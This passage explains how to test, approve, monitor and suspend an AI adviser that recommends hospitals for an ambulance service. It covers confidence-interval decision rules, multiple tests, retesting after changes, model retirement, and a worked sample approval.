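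*RISED* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests for medical decision software before hospitals start using it, offers a useful rule for turning test results into a decision. On each main measure, the software passes if the whole 95% confidence interval is on the acceptable side of the limit and fails if the whole interval is on the other side. If the interval includes the limit, the result is inconclusive and the testers need more cases.

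In one test on 820 people from a US health survey, moving the threshold for a positive prediction changed at most 9.8% of the predictions. The verdict was inconclusive, even though 9.8% is below the 10% limit, because the uncertainty interval ran from 7.8% to 11.6%.

The software has to pass every required test, so a good result on one can't make up for a bad result on another. When researchers slightly altered the hospital records of diabetes patients, a prediction model changed only 0.04% of its decisions, far below the 5% limit. But it failed overall because its ability to rank patients by risk varied too much between patient groups.

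RISED also corrects for the number of tests, because eight tests give more chances of a false alarm than one. If an adviser must pass every test to be approved, this correction isn't needed to keep bad advisers out. An adviser whose true failure rate is at the limit for one test has at most a 5% chance of approval at 95% confidence, however many other tests there are. But requiring a pass on every test makes it more likely that a good adviser will be rejected. An adviser with a 90% chance of passing each of six independent tests passes all six only 53% of the time. Making each test larger improves a good adviser's chance of passing.

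Bellibatlu and colleagues recommend about 1,500 cases to distinguish a flip rate of 4% or 6% from a limit of 5%. This seems too few, because by the standard formula an adviser with a true rate of 4% needs about 2,700 cases for an 80% chance of passing. The researchers also acknowledge that their calculation for the diabetes records treated hospital visits as independent although some patients had several, which makes the intervals too narrow. They tested RISED on conventional prediction models that use tables of data, so their tests don't justify applying its default limits to language models. The decision rule, however, works for any failure rate.

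### Judging the properties together

The separate pass rates don't show how many cases pass all four tests. Suppose an adviser gives a repeatable answer in 98% of cases, a feasible one in 99%, adequate grounds in 97% and a timely answer in 98%. The failure rates add up to 8%. If no case fails more than one test, 92% of cases pass all four. If the failures overlap as much as possible, 97% do. The testers can find the true figure only by scoring the same cases on all four properties.

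*On the Reliability of AI Planning Software in Real-Time Applications* (Chen, Bastani and Tsao, 1995) defines reliability so that a request counts as a success only if the system plans and carries out a response before the deadline. An ambulance service could similarly report the share of calls in which the dispatcher received a correct, feasible and checkable recommendation within 20 seconds.

Improving one property can also damage another. Suppose the service decides to call the model five times in parallel and take a vote, and each call meets the deadline 98% of the time. If the delays are independent, all five calls meet it only 90.4% of the time:

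0.98⁵ = 0.904

Each of the five calls would have to be on time in 99.8% of cases for all five to be on time in 99%. The required rate is lower if the calls tend to be late together, for instance because they share a busy server.

Other repairs have similar drawbacks. Deterministic serving can delay answers, and a prompt that steadies the advice can make it less responsive to real changes. A stricter verifier lets fewer infeasible recommendations through but sends more calls to the fallback. For this reason, Bellibatlu and colleagues advise rerunning every RISED test after any repair.

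### What a change makes invalid

A test result remains valid after a change only if the change can't affect what the test measured. The table applies this rule to the hospital adviser.

| Change | Results to discard | Evidence that can stand |
|---|---|---|
| Model version or reasoning settings | All five properties and accuracy | The verifier's own tests |
| Prompt | All five properties and accuracy | The verifier's own tests |
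| Source or format of the bed data | All five, because the model and the verifier both read the data | Tests of the fallback timer |
| Verifier's rules | Feasibility, response time and the share of calls that get the fallback | Repeatability and stability of the model's proposals |
| Serving software or hardware | Response time, determinism and, until a rerun, repeatability | The verifier's own tests |
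| Mix of calls | The overall failure rates | Failure rates for each type of call, with new weights |

After a small change to the adviser, testers can rerun a fixed set of cases to find out quickly whether a full test is worthwhile. They should run the old and new versions in the same period, several times per case, so that they can subtract the flips that occur between runs of the same version. Experts should then judge each case in which the usual recommendation has changed.

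Suppose a new version corrects 20 old errors in a set of 500 cases but makes 12 new ones. Accuracy has risen by 1.6 percentage points, but 12 patients who would have gone to the right hospital now go to the wrong one. The improvement could also be due to chance. An exact McNemar test, which Bellibatlu and colleagues used to compare two temperatures in their study of clinical agents, uses only the 32 cases that changed. If the new version were equally likely to correct an error or introduce one, a split at least this uneven would occur about 22% of the time.

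A fixed test set becomes less useful as developers learn its contents and adjust the prompt to them. The service should keep part of the set secret and replace some cases every year. After fixing a failure, the service can't rerun the failed case and add the success to its earlier clean results, because those results came from the old version. A claim about the new version needs new cases.

### When the provider retires the model

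A provider of hosted models can withdraw a version on a date it chooses. A validated adviser's approval ends on that date, because moving to the successor invalidates every result that depends on the model version. The successor needs just as much testing even if the provider reports that it scores higher on benchmarks, since it may fail on different cases.

The notice period therefore has to be long enough for a failed test, a correction and a retest. If a full test takes eight weeks and a correction takes four, this takes 20 weeks. Six months' notice leaves about six weeks to spare, but three months' notice allows only one test. The contract should specify the notice period, guarantee access to both versions during the comparison and forbid the provider from automatically redirecting requests to the successor. If no replacement passes in time, the service has to work without an adviser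 until one does.

Once a version is retired, an organisation also can't rerun an old case on it after an accident, so the stored answers have to be complete by then. An organisation that runs an open model itself can keep the version for as long as it can maintain the hardware and software.

### Signals that should suspend the adviser

The ambulance service can suspend the system with fairly little disruption, because its dispatchers already have a fallback. It should set the triggers for suspension before launch, when nobody is yet under pressure to keep the system running.

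Some signals justify suspension after a single occurrence. These include a response from a model version that the service hasn't tested, a bed register that has stopped updating, and serious harm to a patient that the advice may have caused.

Rarer failures need a threshold based on their expected number. If the adviser were at the limit of one infeasible recommendation in 1,000, the service would see about ten a year, or 0.19 a week. By chance alone, two or more would occur in about one week in 60, and three or more in about one week in 1,000. The service should therefore investigate if it sees two in a week and suspend the adviser if it sees three.

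Gradual changes are harder to notice. Besides resubmitting a fixed set of cases every week, the service can track how often calls end in the fallback and how often dispatchers override the advice. A rise in overrides may mean the advice has become worse, while a fall to almost zero may mean dispatchers have stopped checking it. The service can test whether they still check by planting errors in simulated calls.

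### A specimen decision for the hospital adviser

In this invented example, the ambulance service tests one configuration of its adviser against the five requirements, testing the two parts of the second separately. The adviser has passed a separate accuracy test. The testers use a random sample of last year's calls and count each call once.

| Requirement | Limit | Failures | 95% upper bound | Verdict |
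|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer in all five runs | 2% | 11 of 1,000 | 1.8% | Pass |
| Same answer after harmless changes | 3% | 19 of 1,000 | 2.8% | Pass |
| Different answer after relevant changes | 1% | 4 of 980 | 0.93% | Pass |
| Feasible when the dispatcher accepts it | 0.1% | 0 of 3,200 | 0.094% | Pass |
| Grounds match their sources and justify the choice | 1% | 3 of 1,000 | 0.77% | Pass |
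| On screen within 20 seconds | 1% | 61 of 2,000 | 3.8% | Fail |

The response-time result is a clear failure because even the 95% lower bound on the true rate, 2.4%, is well above the limit.

Of the 61 late answers, 52 come from calls where the crew attached the patient's earlier medical records. These calls make up only 6% of the total (120 of the 2,000 requests), and the model reasons much longer on them. The supplier offers to shorten the model's reasoning, but that would invalidate all the other results. The service decides to keep the adviser for calls without attached records. For calls with records, the dispatch software will show the fallback immediately.

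The remaining 1,880 requests had 9 late answers, which would pass. But the service chose the restriction after seeing those results, so it can't use them as evidence. It tests 2,000 new requests without attached records, and 10 are late. The upper bound is 0.85%, within the limit.

The testers then recalculate the other results without the excluded calls. To be cautious, they assume that all the earlier failures occurred in the remaining calls. Every bound is still within its limit, but some are very close. The bound for relevant changes is 0.99% against a limit of 1%, and the bound for feasibility is 0.0996% against a limit of 0.1%.

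The medical director signs this decision:

- Approved use: recommending a hospital for calls without attached records, with a dispatcher making the final choice. The dispatch software enforces the restriction.
- Configuration: the tested versions of the model, prompt, verifier, data connections and dispatch software. Any change triggers the retests in the service's change table.
- Expiry: 12 months from today, or the model's retirement date if that comes first. Tests of a successor start at least 20 weeks before the expiry date.
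- Suspension: the agreed triggers apply from the first day. Only the medical director can lift a suspension, after a written explanation of the cause and any retests it requires.
- Known cost: about 600 calls a year get no recommendation. They include many of the patients with complicated histories, for whom a good recommendation might have been most useful.
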